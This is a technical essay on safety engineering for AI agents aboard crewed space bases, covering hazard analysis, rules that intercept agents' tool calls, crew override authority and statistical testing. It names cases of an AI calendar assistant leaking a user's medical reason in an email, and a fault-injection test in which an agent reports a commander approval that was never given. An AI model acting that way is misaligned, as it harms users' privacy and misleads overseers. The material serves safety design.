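Thoth is safe partly because it keeps measurements apart from guesses. An agent with many tools can easily mix the two, because each tool's output is added to the text the model works from. An old note saying that a cabin is empty then appears in the same text as a live reading from the cabin's sensor.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining STPA with information-flow control, a computer security technique that labels data and restricts where it may go. In its example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. An AI office assistant that resolves calendar clashes moves the meeting but reveals the reason in its email to a colleague. Reading the calendar and sending email are both permitted, so the harm comes from the medical information passing from the calendar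 to the email.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such losses, derive requirements from them, and turn those requirements into precise rules on data and on the order of tool calls. Each tool would have to be labelled with what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is verified. A program separate from the agent would intercept each call and apply four kinds of rule. The examples on the right are invented.

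| Rule | In the calendar | On a Mars base |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details may not go into an email | An agent's notes may not serve as proof that a cabin is empty |
| Require | After moving a meeting, notify everyone invited | After switching off the pump, alert the spacewalk team |
| Allow | Send the first notice without asking the user | Read any sensor |
| Confirm | Ask the user before revealing a private reason | Ask the commander before cutting a cabin's heating |

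Reserving confirmation for doubtful or serious cases matters because people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking.

The evaluation so far is small. Doshi and colleagues described the calendar assistant in Alloy, a language for formal models, and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found a leak of private data without the rules but none with them, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings under the rules. Doshi and colleagues leave the program that would intercept real tool calls to future work, and nobody has yet shown that tools would label their data correctly. They also say that agents in safety-critical settings may deserve very little autonomy or none.

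Little research on agents addresses deriving requirements in this way. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that requirements received the smallest share of the work. It also found limited evidence from sustained operation.

### Six fixed limits for a small satellite

*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) describes a design for checking AI decisions aboard a small satellite that is out of contact for most of each orbit. The design, called Glass Box, has six fixed constraints, which cover spare power, temperature, risk of collision, battery charge, radiation and the AI model's uncertainty. It approves an action that meets all six. If an action violates a constraint less seriously, Glass Box flags the violation and substitutes a safe default action. If the violation is serious, it blocks the action. Each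 constraint is a simple comparison, so the checking time depends on the number of constraints, not the size of the AI model.

In Barma and colleagues' worked example, a satellite is three minutes from entering Earth's shadow when its AI proposes analysing images for wildfires. The solar panels supply 4.20 watts, the satellite is using 3.70 watts and the analysis needs another 0.52. Running it would leave a shortfall of 0.02 watts, but the constraint requires a surplus of at least 0.5 watts. Glass Box flags the request and postpones it for six minutes, when they say the satellite will be back in sunlight.

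The timing looks wrong. In an orbit at this height, the dark period usually lasts about half an hour, so six minutes later the satellite would normally be in shadow with no solar power. The check correctly rejects the request, but the suggested fix would probably fail the same check.

The formula causes a bigger problem when the satellite is in shadow. It compares solar power with consumption and ignores the battery, so every action fails the check, even switching on a heater to stop the battery from freezing. The satellite's behavior then depends entirely on the default action.

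Barma and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes only from analysis and simulation, that the constraints are fixed for one type of mission, and that they have yet to take hardware measurements. They used model-checking software to verify that their rules are consistent with one another, but consistent rules can still describe the orbit incorrectly.

### When refusing is the dangerous answer

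Refusing by default is appropriate for must-not-work functions, such as venting an occupied module, but refusing a must-work function can cause the loss. For example, if the check rejects a command to restart the airlock pump because a spacesuit reading is missing, two people may be unable to get back inside.

The default should therefore depend on what state it leaves the equipment in. Switching off the pump needs proof that nobody will need it, but switching it back on shouldn't. The restart still needs some limits, such as one attempt at a time, but missing information about the crew is a reason to restart the pump.

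Each must-work function also needs a fallback that operates without the agent's request or the check's permission. For the invented base, these might be:

| Function | What a refusal could do | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the airlock pump | Leave people outside | A timer restarts it when the permit ends or suit readings stop; a hand pump at the airlock |
| Keep a carbon dioxide scrubber running | Let the air become dangerous | The second scrubber starts automatically; the crew can start either by hand |
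| Recall a spacewalk crew | Keep them out too long | An alarm in each suit, set before they leave and updated as they walk |
| Vent a burning module | Let the fire spread | A hand-operated valve in the next module, for use after a headcount |

No automatic default can determine when to vent, so the base must let someone see clearly who is inside and open the valve.

A simple device should run the automatic fallbacks. GURU follows an older design called Simplex. Grosvenor and colleagues explain that Simplex switches control from an unverified program to a verified one when the system nears its safe limits. For the pump, the verified part could be little more than a timer and a relay. It should have its own power and wiring so it still works if the computer running the check crashes.

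The permit has to leave time for the fallback to fail once. When the 45-minute outage ends, the crew will have 74 minutes of suit time and need 50, a surplus of 24. If the first restart fails after 15 minutes, they still have 59 minutes and the base can try again. The original request would also have passed with a 65-minute outage, but the surplus would be only 4 minutes. A failed restart would then leave too little time for a second attempt.

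The answer "obtain more information" needs a deadline for the same reason. The base must stop waiting at *t*₃ − *t*₄, where *t*₄ is the time the protective action takes, and start the fallback with the information it has. Thoth could hold indefinitely without endangering anyone because its outpost was empty. If the dead power unit had been running a scrubber for four people, their air would have kept getting worse during the hold, even if the hold was correct and fully certified.

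Rules that require an agent to act must respond to physical conditions as well as to agents' actions. In the calendar example from Doshi and colleagues, the assistant must send a notice after it changes a meeting, so its own action triggers the requirement. But a scrubber can stop without any agent acting, so a reading from the airflow sensor has to trigger the rule to start the other scrubber.

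## Who decides in an emergency: crew, AI agents and ground

A simple sensor can start a spare scrubber without anyone's permission because there is little to decide. But when an alarm may be false and no rule clearly fits, someone has to choose between acting on a guess and waiting for evidence. NASA faced that choice on the International Space Station in January 2015, and engineers at NASA Ames have since used the same alarm to design an AI system for a crew near Mars.

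### The ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

In the American part of the station, loops of water collect heat from the modules and pass it through heat exchangers to loops of ammonia outside. If a heat exchanger leaks, ammonia can enter the water and then the cabin. According to NASA's *The International Space Station*, even small quantities of this grade of ammonia are fatal.

The alarm indicated an ammonia leak in the Node 2 module. Software immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between the modules. The crew followed a memorised drill and moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems. They closed the hatch behind them, tested the air with a sensitive detector and found no ammonia.

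In Houston, controllers looked for other signs that a real leak should produce. One possible sign is a sudden rise in the level of the water loop's reserve tank, because only ammonia could be forcing its way in. The expected signs were missing. Lopez-Francos and colleagues recount that controllers traced the alarm to a false indication from a data unit, a computer that collects readings from other equipment, and that switching the unit off and on again cleared it. Controllers also started a pump in the internal cooling system before they concluded that nothing had leaked. The crew returned after nine hours. According to NASA, nobody had anticipated this fault, and engineers hadn't considered it credible.

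| Step in 2015 | Who did it | Near Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the fans and close the vents | Software | Unchanged |
| Move to a refuge, close the hatch and test the air there | Crew, from memory | Unchanged, if the ship has a refuge without ammonia |
| Notice that the other signs of a leak are missing | Ground | Crew or an onboard agent, or the ground much later |
| Find the faulty data unit and restart it | Ground | The same |
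| Decide that the crew can return | Ground | Crew |

The protective steps would still work far from Earth, but the ground could no longer diagnose the problem quickly. The crew couldn't simply take over the diagnosis with their current displays. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues write in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that station crews typically have no access to the telemetry that controllers monitor. Controllers may even change the vehicle's settings to test an idea without the crew knowing. A Mars ship would need to show this data in the refuge, where the crew would be when they needed it.

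Earth could still help if the crew could wait. Nine hours is enough for 12 exchanges at the longest round-trip delay of 44 minutes. But how long the crew can wait depends on where they shelter. At the carbon dioxide production rate used for the two-scrubber base, four people in 150 cubic metres of air with no working scrubber would raise the level from 2 to 3 mmHg in about 2 hours 10 minutes, enough time for only two exchanges.

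Urgent anomalies may be frequent on a new ship. Buckland and colleagues put the station's rate at three to four a year early in its life, about twice its lifetime average. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on Mission Control's expertise to deal with a significant anomaly.

### How the NASA Ames design handles the same alarm

In October 2026, Lopez-Francos and colleagues moved this event to a ship bound for Mars. They call an action "epistemic" if it gathers information, such as asking the crew whether they noticed haze or irritation, and "operational" if it changes the vehicle or commits the crew to a serious response. Once the crew authorises an operational action, a separate, predictable program carries it out.

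The separate layer that checks the agent's authority also covers requests for information. In the demonstration, it refused to let a crew member enter the suspect module to inspect it, so the system used the robot instead. Programs other than the language model rank the causes by likelihood and keep the official record, so a claim isn't recorded as fact just because someone made it in conversation.

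That record distinguishes between a reading of no ammonia, a failed attempt to take a reading, and no attempt at all. A 2013 NASA training exercise shows why the difference matters. Instructors cut off a data unit, and controllers could no longer see the reserve tank's level in one cooling loop. An agent that saw no rise in the level and took this as evidence against a leak would have done so without any data on the level.

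In the replay, the system starts with three possible causes: a real leak, a false indication and some other cooling fault. The crew report no haze or irritation, which makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the module stays isolated. A flying robot already inside the module finds no ammonia near the heat exchanger, and diagnostics show that the data unit is in an inconsistent state. A false indication is now the leading explanation. The crew authorise a restart and the alarm clears.

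Even then, the system doesn't declare the module safe, and the design requires an independent measurement of the cabin air and confirmation from the crew before anyone returns. The restart shows only that the data unit has recovered. A negative reading in one place doesn't show that the whole cabin is clear, because ammonia can linger in still air a few metres away, especially with the fans off.

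It is safer to treat any action that changes the vehicle as operational, even if its purpose is to gather evidence. The robot in the replay was already in the module, but if it had been outside, someone would have had to open a hatch to send it in, which would have broken the isolation. The pump that controllers started in 2015 also provided evidence, but if the leak had been real, the pump might have carried ammonia further round the loop.

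Lopez-Francos and colleagues ran a single integration demonstration, with a simulated ammonia reading and a wheeled robot in place of the flying one, and didn't measure whether diagnosis improved. The replay was an easy case because all the evidence supported the answer that controllers found in 2015. Cases with missing, delayed or conflicting evidence still need to be tested.

### The Artemis II leak warning

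About 15 minutes before Artemis II's burn towards the Moon, a false leak warning raised the question of whether to start a burn that the crew couldn't easily undo. The crew had prepared for such an event, and a photograph in the Canadian Space Agency's *Training to react in case of an emergency in space* shows them fully suited in a simulator in June 2025, rehearsing a cabin leak.

Astronaut Jeremy Hansen later said the crew had to consider whether they would need to end the mission early (Harker, 2026, *Artemis II astronauts received terrifying warning message*). The crew helped check the data, but Houston had the authority to let the mission proceed.

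The burn lasted five minutes and was the last major engine firing of the mission, according to CNN's *Artemis II begins its journey to the moon* (2026). It put the ship on a path round the Moon and back to Earth. For a few hours afterwards the crew could still have turned round, Harker writes, but after that carrying on round the Moon would have been quicker. They were due home about eight days after the burn. Their suits could support them in a depressurised cabin for up to six days (144 hours), according to the blog modemworld.me. If these figures are right, a crew that found a serious leak too late to turn back could have run out of life support two days from home.

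Dobrijevic reports that, according to pilot Victor Glover, the same warning five minutes later could have changed the outcome. With less time to check the pressure, the crew and Houston might have had to call off the burn over a false alarm or go ahead without knowing whether the warning was real. Okaz places the warning minutes after the "point of no return", which conflicts with the other accounts. By then, the crew and Houston would have been deciding whether to turn back.

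Another alarm left the crew less room for debate. Commander Reid Wiseman told CBS News that a warning woke all four of them in the night, indicating that fuel was leaking from the spacecraft. They had procedures that they had to carry out at once, so nobody needed to work out who was in charge. Agreeing in advance on who has authority is most valuable for alarms like this one, which may come when everyone is asleep.

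### Who should have the final say

Astronauts mostly want to keep the authority to make decisions. For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) invited 123 people to take a survey, and 25 replied. Most of the 25 had been astronauts or analog astronauts, who live through simulated missions on Earth. None favoured letting AI make decisions fully autonomously. They preferred an AI assistant under human supervision and considered an always-available override essential. They would accept more risk from AI in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation.

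The sample is small, and people chose whether to answer. Even if the 25 respondents had been picked at random, up to 12 of the 123 could favour full autonomy, at 95% confidence. The survey also measured only preferences, so it does not show whether a crew that prefers to approve every action is safer as a result.

Studies of delayed communication also support moving decisions from Earth to the crew. Mavrakis, Law and Shum, in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, review station research in which delays of 50 seconds worsened crews' performance, stress and mood. Astronauts in that research suggested more autonomy for the crew and fewer exchanges with the ground. In simulated missions, longer delays increased controllers' workload and led to failed tasks, and crews sometimes didn't acknowledge commands. These findings don't show that the crew should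 hand decisions on to an AI agent, and Mavrakis and colleagues want people to stay involved.

Requiring crew approval for every consequential act would be too slow in some emergencies. In 2015, the station's software closed the vents without waiting for permission. If the leak had been real, ammonia could have spread during the wait. The Ames design therefore allows protective actions that people approve before the flight, when they have time to examine how those actions could affect other teams.

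A protective action can itself cause harm. In a second scenario from Lopez-Francos and colleagues, a dusty, badly seated power connector at a lunar base overheats, and one option is to isolate that part of the power system. If the same connector feeds a fan in an occupied cabin, isolating it recreates the hazard of the sleeping cabin. The hazard analysis therefore needs a separate entry for each automatic action, including how long the action may last.

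Some situations fit no approved action, and as the communication delay to Earth grows, the ground is less able to decide what to do in time. Anderson argues that ships on long missions need a high degree of autonomy in decision-making, independent of specialists on Earth. The delay alone is a reason to give the crew more authority, since they are aboard and seconds away from any switch. There is also a case for letting AI agents decide more of these situations themselves, but it has to rest on the crew's limits. There are few of them, they sleep, and they can't know every system as well as the specialists on Earth.

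Buckland and colleagues accept that onboard AI may have to help with monitoring but expect the crew to make urgent diagnoses, on the grounds that AI won't replace human creativity and critical thinking. They don't test that assumption, and it could become outdated. If an agent became better than the crew at diagnosis, requiring approval could do more harm than good. Let *e* be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the crew catch, and *w* the share of correct proposals that they wrongly refuse or approve too late. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, approval helps only when

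*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong and the crew catch half of them. Requiring the crew's approval then prevents errors in 1% of cases. If the crew also block or delay 3% of the correct proposals, approval does harm in 2.9% of cases, nearly three times as many. The balance shifts towards requiring approval when a wrong action would be far worse than a late one, as with venting an occupied module. Nobody has measured how often a crew working with such a system would catch wrong proposals, or block or delay correct ones, so there is no good evidence yet for dropping the approval requirement for actions that could kill someone.

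### Overload, over-trust and lost skill

Relying on approval assumes that someone has time to think about each request. If an agent asked for 30 approvals in an hour and each took three minutes to consider, one person would need 90 minutes. Controllers in Houston train for years to follow more than a dozen voice channels at once, and each still concentrates on one system. On a small crew, each person would cover several. Giving people too many roles can also cause problems on the ground. Rabie (2026), in *Human Error Caused a $4.1 Million Mishap at NASA's Deep Space Network*, reports that an investigation into damage to one of NASA's largest deep-space antennas found that operators had been working beyond their usual roles. The investigation also blamed software weaknesses and an undocumented failure, so workload was only part of the cause.

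The usual remedy is for the agent to ask the crew for approval less often. The crew can approve a whole protective sequence in advance, leave routine sensor readings to the agent, and save their attention for actions that are hard to undo. This works only if the analysts have sorted the actions correctly beforehand.

Over-trust is harder to fix. A tired astronaut may approve a single clear recommendation without checking it if the agent has been right for months. Anderson's respondents described their trust in AI as moderate and wanted explanations from it, but they weren't under pressure when they answered the survey. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The Ames design offers a better safeguard by keeping the robot's original image as the main evidence and storing the AI's interpretation separately, so the crew can look for themselves. For a serious decision, one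 crew member could write down a likely cause before seeing the agent's diagnosis.

That exercise would also help with the third problem, that people who only approve diagnoses may forget how to make them. NASA requires controllers to keep training and passing evaluations after they qualify, and its instructors invent unlikely failures. In one Apollo simulation, they disabled the main spacecraft, which led controllers to think about using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Nobody wrote detailed procedures, but when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the team already had rough ideas about what to do. A Mars crew could practise in the same way, with an onboard agent inventing the failures, though the sessions would take time from their other work.

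### What an override should allow

An "always-available override" can mean stopping an agent or cancelling a protective action, and the two carry different risks. Stopping an agent before it opens a hatch is usually safe, but cancelling an automatic isolation because the alarm looks false could poison everyone aboard if the alarm is real.

A mission could let any crew member stop an agent's action or order a protective move, such as closing a vent, at any time. The order has to reach the equipment without passing through the agent. Removing a protection would need a new measurement and a second person's agreement. If waiting for them would kill someone, the commander could act alone, record the reason and explain it to Earth afterwards. A Mars commander would need this power in writing before launch, since waiving a flight rule now requires approval from the ground. The mission would also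 have to name a successor, in case the commander is asleep or behind the closed hatch. No agent should have this power, because agents could then override the checks that limit what they can do.

Crews sometimes depart from the expected response. Daily Planet DC (2026) retells how the crew of a punctured station should have gone to their Soyuz lifeboat but stayed to save the station. They had to remove or cut 21 cables to close the hatch on the leak, which took 12 minutes and left them with only about 12 minutes of air. The crew and the station survived, but one good outcome doesn't show that staying was the right choice. They would have lost the station under a rule that forbade all such choices, but a crew might one day die if everything is left to its judgment.

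### Comparing the time available with the time needed

Designers can settle many of these cases before launch by estimating three quantities for each alarm:

- *T*: the time in which starting to act would still help, as in the limit on approval from Earth
- *q*: the time needed to find the cause with the people, agents and instruments aboard
- *a*: the time needed to get approval from someone who is awake and can see the evidence

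If *q* + *a* is comfortably less than *T*, the crew should diagnose first and then decide. If there is time for approval but not for a diagnosis, they should decide on the evidence they have. If *a* alone is longer than *T*, only an automatic action approved in advance can help. The punctured station had about 24 minutes of air when the crew began clearing the hatch, and clearing it took 12, so *T* was about 12 minutes. Even if Houston had answered instantly, approval from Earth could have arrived in time only if the signal delay was less than six minutes each way.

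When there isn't time to find the cause, the cost of a false alarm becomes important. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the harm that protective action would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of taking that action for nothing. Acting is better on average when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

For a toxic gas alarm, *C* might be nine hours of lost work for each of four people, and *L* their deaths. If the deaths counted as 100,000 times worse than the lost work, isolating the module would be right whenever the chance of a real leak exceeded about 1 in 100,000. The software can isolate the module immediately and leave checking for a false alarm until later.

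The sum comes out differently for a leak warning before a major burn, because the protective action is to call off the burn and perhaps lose the mission. Suppose the mission judged losing the crew to be 100 times worse than that. It should then call off the burn if the chance of a real leak is above about 1%. With an invented 10% chance that such a warning is real, the burn is off. But suppose a real leak would show up in the cabin pressure 99 times out of 100, and the pressure is steady. The chance of a leak falls to

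(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.1%

and the burn can go ahead. A crew near Mars could take that reading themselves, provided it came from a sensor that didn't share the fault behind the alarm.

| Alarm | *T* | Time to find the cause | Cost of a false alarm | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas | Perhaps minutes | Hours | A lost working day | Software isolates the module; the crew decide when to return |
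| Suspected leak before a burn | 15 minutes | Minutes, with a separate pressure sensor | A delayed or lost mission | The commander |
| Punctured module | About 12 minutes | Almost none, if the crew can see the leak | A sealed-off module | Whoever is nearest the hatch |

These estimates can be wrong, and *T* is the most dangerous one to overestimate. The designers should use its shortest plausible value and give each request the agent makes a deadline and a default in case nobody answers. The vents stay closed by default after the gas alarm. The engine stays off by default unless missing the burn would strand the crew, and the designers have to identify those burns before the flight.

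## Testing the rules and the analysis before a crew depends on them

A permission can pass every review and still get someone killed if the analysts missed a hazard, the software lets through a request that breaks a constraint, or the crew and the agents behave differently from what the designers assumed. Each kind of mistake needs its own test. For instance, a million perfect runs of the airlock pump check wouldn't reveal a hazard that nobody had put into the simulator.

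### Which method finds more

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and failure-modes analysis. In autumn 2014 they divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each method, the groups had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

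| Average per task | STPA | Failure modes | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest but also produced the most per hour. The differences in the first row were statistically significant, but the three shares add up to 100%, which would happen if the total were the three lists joined together, with a requirement found by two methods counted twice. The row would then show which method gave the longest list and leave out the real hazards that all three missed. The second row avoids the double counting, but part of its classification came from Leveson, who developed STPA.

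The students had little experience of safety analysis, and each group handed in one list per task, so the comparison rests on nine lists. The case studies of the HTV cargo ship and of crewed and uncrewed aircraft also favoured STPA or its extension, but the methods' developers took part in both. These studies give no reason to assume that any list of hazards is complete, even one that combines several methods.

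A mission can estimate how many hazards its list is missing by having two teams analyse the base separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team has found 30 of the first team's 40, or three quarters. If its 50 hazards are also three quarters of the total, there are about 67 in all. Together the teams have found 60, so about seven are still missing. This estimate is too low when both teams have the same training, because they tend to overlook the same things. At least one team should therefore come from outside the project.

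### Hazard analysis drafted by language models

STPA produces a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a system with only 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 causal scenarios. They had GPT-4o draft 50 of each for an aircraft braking system, an example from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Reviewers who knew STPA judged 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 wrong. They judged 49 of the 50 scenarios correct and useful. In earlier studies with older models, at most about half of the output was correct.

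The score for the scenarios is hard to trust. The prompt included hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, including one about a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. They also judged only what the model wrote, so the study doesn't show what the model left out, and an omission could kill someone on a Mars base.

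Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, use ordinary program code to reduce omissions. Their tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and STPA question, and the language model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. The model may still answer badly or overlook a context.

They then applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included a model changing between runs without anyone noticing and a report going out with known errors. From these hazards they derived eight principles for running such a tool, and they wrote 21 more for the analysis it produces. When two strong models used the tool to analyse its own design, a keyword search of their output found all eight principles for running the tool and 18 of the 21 for the analysis. For a weaker pair of models, the search found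 three of the eight and 12 of the 21.

However, the models had all 29 principles in their instructions, so they didn't have to work them out. Over three runs with no principles in the instructions, the weaker pair mentioned 4.7 of the eight on average, compared with 3.0 when it had the full list. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the keyword count can't measure how good the instructions are. A separate test gives better support for the 21 principles. On 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard, the principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

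The most important result for anyone planning to use such a tool is how much the models differed. With the same instructions and settings, five models analysed a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. No safety engineer analysed the same systems for comparison, so nobody knows whether the longest lists were thorough or padded. One model's answers broke off in eight slots, and the tool recorded these as "not applicable", with a note in the log. A reviewer should treat such a slot as unanalysed, since it might cover a hazard such as switching off a fan while someone sleeps.

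*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) links generated scenarios to real events. It uses about 10,000 voluntary incident reports from pilots, controllers and others in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, with 1,993 held back for testing. Given an outcome such as a declared emergency, a small language model lists contributing factors and writes a story that connects them. The program then finds the most similar held-back reports so that an analyst can read what happened in those cases.

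They measured how often the output was invalid, for example because it described the wrong outcome, and how similar it was to real events. The rate of invalid output ranged from 4% to 98% across twelve combinations of model, prompt and training, and was 13% for the combination they chose. It fell to zero when a search program picked the factors and the language model wrote only the story. With the chosen combination, the factors that a scenario shared with its closest real report made up, on average, 46% of all the factors in either.

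Similarity to the archive is an odd target for hazard analysis, because a new and important danger may resemble nothing in it. The archive also contains few fatal accidents, since people report what they noticed and survived. Mascia and colleagues dropped the fields that describe a second aircraft to keep the prompts short, but an AI-directed base would most need scenarios in which two controllers interact. Their plausibility score also needs care, because it reflects whether causes have occurred together at least once, not how often. The paper treats two formulas for the score as equal, but they give 1.5 and 0.67 for its worked example.

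No experts rated these scenarios, and Mascia and colleagues leave analysts to judge how severe each one is and whether it belongs in the hazard log. An analyst also has to check that the story fits the factors. In the paper's sample incident, the factors describe a flight control computer that failed during a climb, but the story is about a wing slat warning before landing.

Most of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so their error rates are probably out of date. Engineers will still need to compare a newer model's list with one that experts wrote independently. The experts should write their list before they read the model's, because people who start from a long, tidy table tend to correct its entries instead of asking what is missing. Engineers can then apply the same overlap estimate to the two lists as they would to lists from two human teams.

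### Surprises that no analysis foresaw

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, objects that analysis at design time can't find every dangerous scenario, however well people do it. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and AI components can change their behaviour during operation. Harel's example is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001, in which a GPS unit reset after a battery change and replaced the target's coordinates with its own position. On a Mars base, an agent that restarts after a power cut might similarly go back to a default list of non-essential circuits.

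The objection is correct, but a good constraint doesn't depend on foreseeing every cause. The pump rule compares the time left in the suits with the time needed to get inside. If a suit leaks for a reason nobody imagined, its remaining time falls and the rule prevents the base from switching off the pump. This protection covers only the hazards on the list. For unlisted hazards, Harel proposes that the system keep checking whether its controllers agree about the situation, and enter a safe mode when it can't tell which one applies. On a crewed base, that safe mode would have to use each function's own fallback.

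Engineers can also revise the constraints from experience. Raeisdanaei and colleagues suggest using live logs and incident reports to update an STPA analysis. After every refusal, override or unexplained alarm, someone at the base could look for an entry in the analysis that covers it. If there were none, they would add one and suspend the permissions it affected. If 5 of the first 40 such events matched no entry, the analysis might be missing about an eighth of the events of this kind. This method finds a gap only after an event exposes it, and that event could kill the crew, so it works best when people report near misses.

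### Injecting faults

Once the constraints exist, engineers have to find out whether the software keeps them when other things go wrong. In fault injection, they cause a fault on purpose, for example by freezing a sensor or cutting the power to a computer, and watch what the rest of the system does. For the airlock pump, the tests might include:

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| The suit readings stop during an outage | The pump restarts |
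| The agent reports an approval that the commander never gave | The check refuses the request |
| The pump's controller acknowledges a command, but the motor doesn't respond | The base reports that the command failed |
| The computer running the check loses power during an outage | The timer restarts the pump without it |
| A power request and a new spacewalk try to reserve the airlock in the same second | Only one gets the reservation |

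A harder version of the first test repeatedly sends an old value with a new time stamp. The reading looks fresh, so the two-minute age limit won't catch it. The check would also have to detect that the suit time has stopped falling.

Engineers should also test both sides of each limit. For a 45-minute outage, with 50 minutes needed afterwards and a reading one minute old, the check should accept a suit time of 96 minutes and refuse 95. Code that subtracted the reading's age twice, or not at all, would fail one of these tests.

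### How many clean runs are enough

Fault injection shows how the system responds to the faults that engineers choose, but not how often it will fail in service. For that they need many runs under realistic conditions. If the true probability of failure in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

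*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Beyond the first row, 3/*n* is a good approximation. Wang ran each setting in Agent Mars 20 times. Even if none of them fails, 20 runs can't rule out a failure rate of about one in seven. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

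The runs must be independent. If engineers repeat 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario largely determines the outcome, they have closer to 30 independent runs than 3,000, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the agent acts. Ten risky requests a day on a 1,000-day mission make 10,000 requests, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about ten failures. Keeping the chance of any failure during the mission to about 1% requires a rate of 1 in a million, and demonstrating that rate takes 3 million clean runs. At a minute per run, that would take almost six years on one simulator or about two days on a thousand. But a thousand copies of a simulator contain the same mistakes about dust and pumps, and more runs won't expose them.

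Testing the layers separately takes far fewer runs. Suppose the agent makes no unsafe requests in 300 runs, which puts its rate of unsafe requests below 1%. If the check then refuses 3,000 unsafe requests in a row, it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, and if the fallback works in all 300 trials, its failure rate is below 1%. Multiplying the three rates gives less than one failure in 10 million requests after 3,600 tests, though with somewhat less than 95% confidence because all three bounds have to hold.

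The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, but a wrong suit reading could mislead both the agent and the check. Engineers also need to test the check with unsafe requests of their own, because a well-behaved agent may never make a request that the check has to refuse.

### Why a new model version restarts much of the count

Clean runs with one version of a model don't show how often the agent will err with a new version, which may respond differently to the same situation. When Tetteh and colleagues gave four models the same description of their tool, with identical settings, one model listed 48 unsafe control actions and another listed 248. Two versions of one model may differ much less than that, but engineers have to test them to find out.

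They also warn that a company hosting a model can change it without notice. A mission should therefore carry its own copy of the model and record a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. It should do the same for the instructions and settings, since changing them can also change what the agent requests.

Some of the evidence still applies after the agent's model is updated. The pump, timer and hand pump are unchanged, and the 3,000 tests of the check still count if its code hasn't changed. The 300 runs of the agent must be repeated, along with any trials of how the crew works with it. The crew may want a better model halfway through the mission, which is a practical reason to rely on the check for safety. Engineers would still need to examine the new version's requests. If it requested many short outages instead of one long one, it could pass every test of suit time and still wear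 out the pump.

### What a simulated Mars mission can show

Neither kind of testing shows what people will do. In an analog mission, a crew lives in an isolated place on Earth as if it were in space. *Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) describes one in which seven people spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah with a voice assistant called Harmony. Harmony ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old.

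The crew tried Harmony a week before the mission and on mission days 4, 8 and 12, the last time outdoors in spacesuits. They asked it questions on 15 prepared situations, from treating a dislocated shoulder to making pancakes from dehydrated ingredients, and rated 13 aspects of using it. All the average ratings were positive, but over the sessions the crew felt less in control of Harmony and trusted its information less.

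The crew gave their lowest rating, 1.86 out of 5, to the answers about a fault in the water supply, the only situation that involved a failed life-support system. This result matters most for safety, but the averages obscure it. Two of the seven crew members were satisfied at the first attempt. Yet the crew's stated confidence in these answers averaged 69%, slightly above the 66% average across all 15 situations. Some also voiced doubts about the advice, so the confidence figure may be a poor guide to whether they would have followed it.

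The ratings record what the crew thought of Harmony's answers, not whether they were right, so they can't show whether Harmony would have kept anyone safe. The questions and the location also changed between sessions, so the study can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of harder questions.

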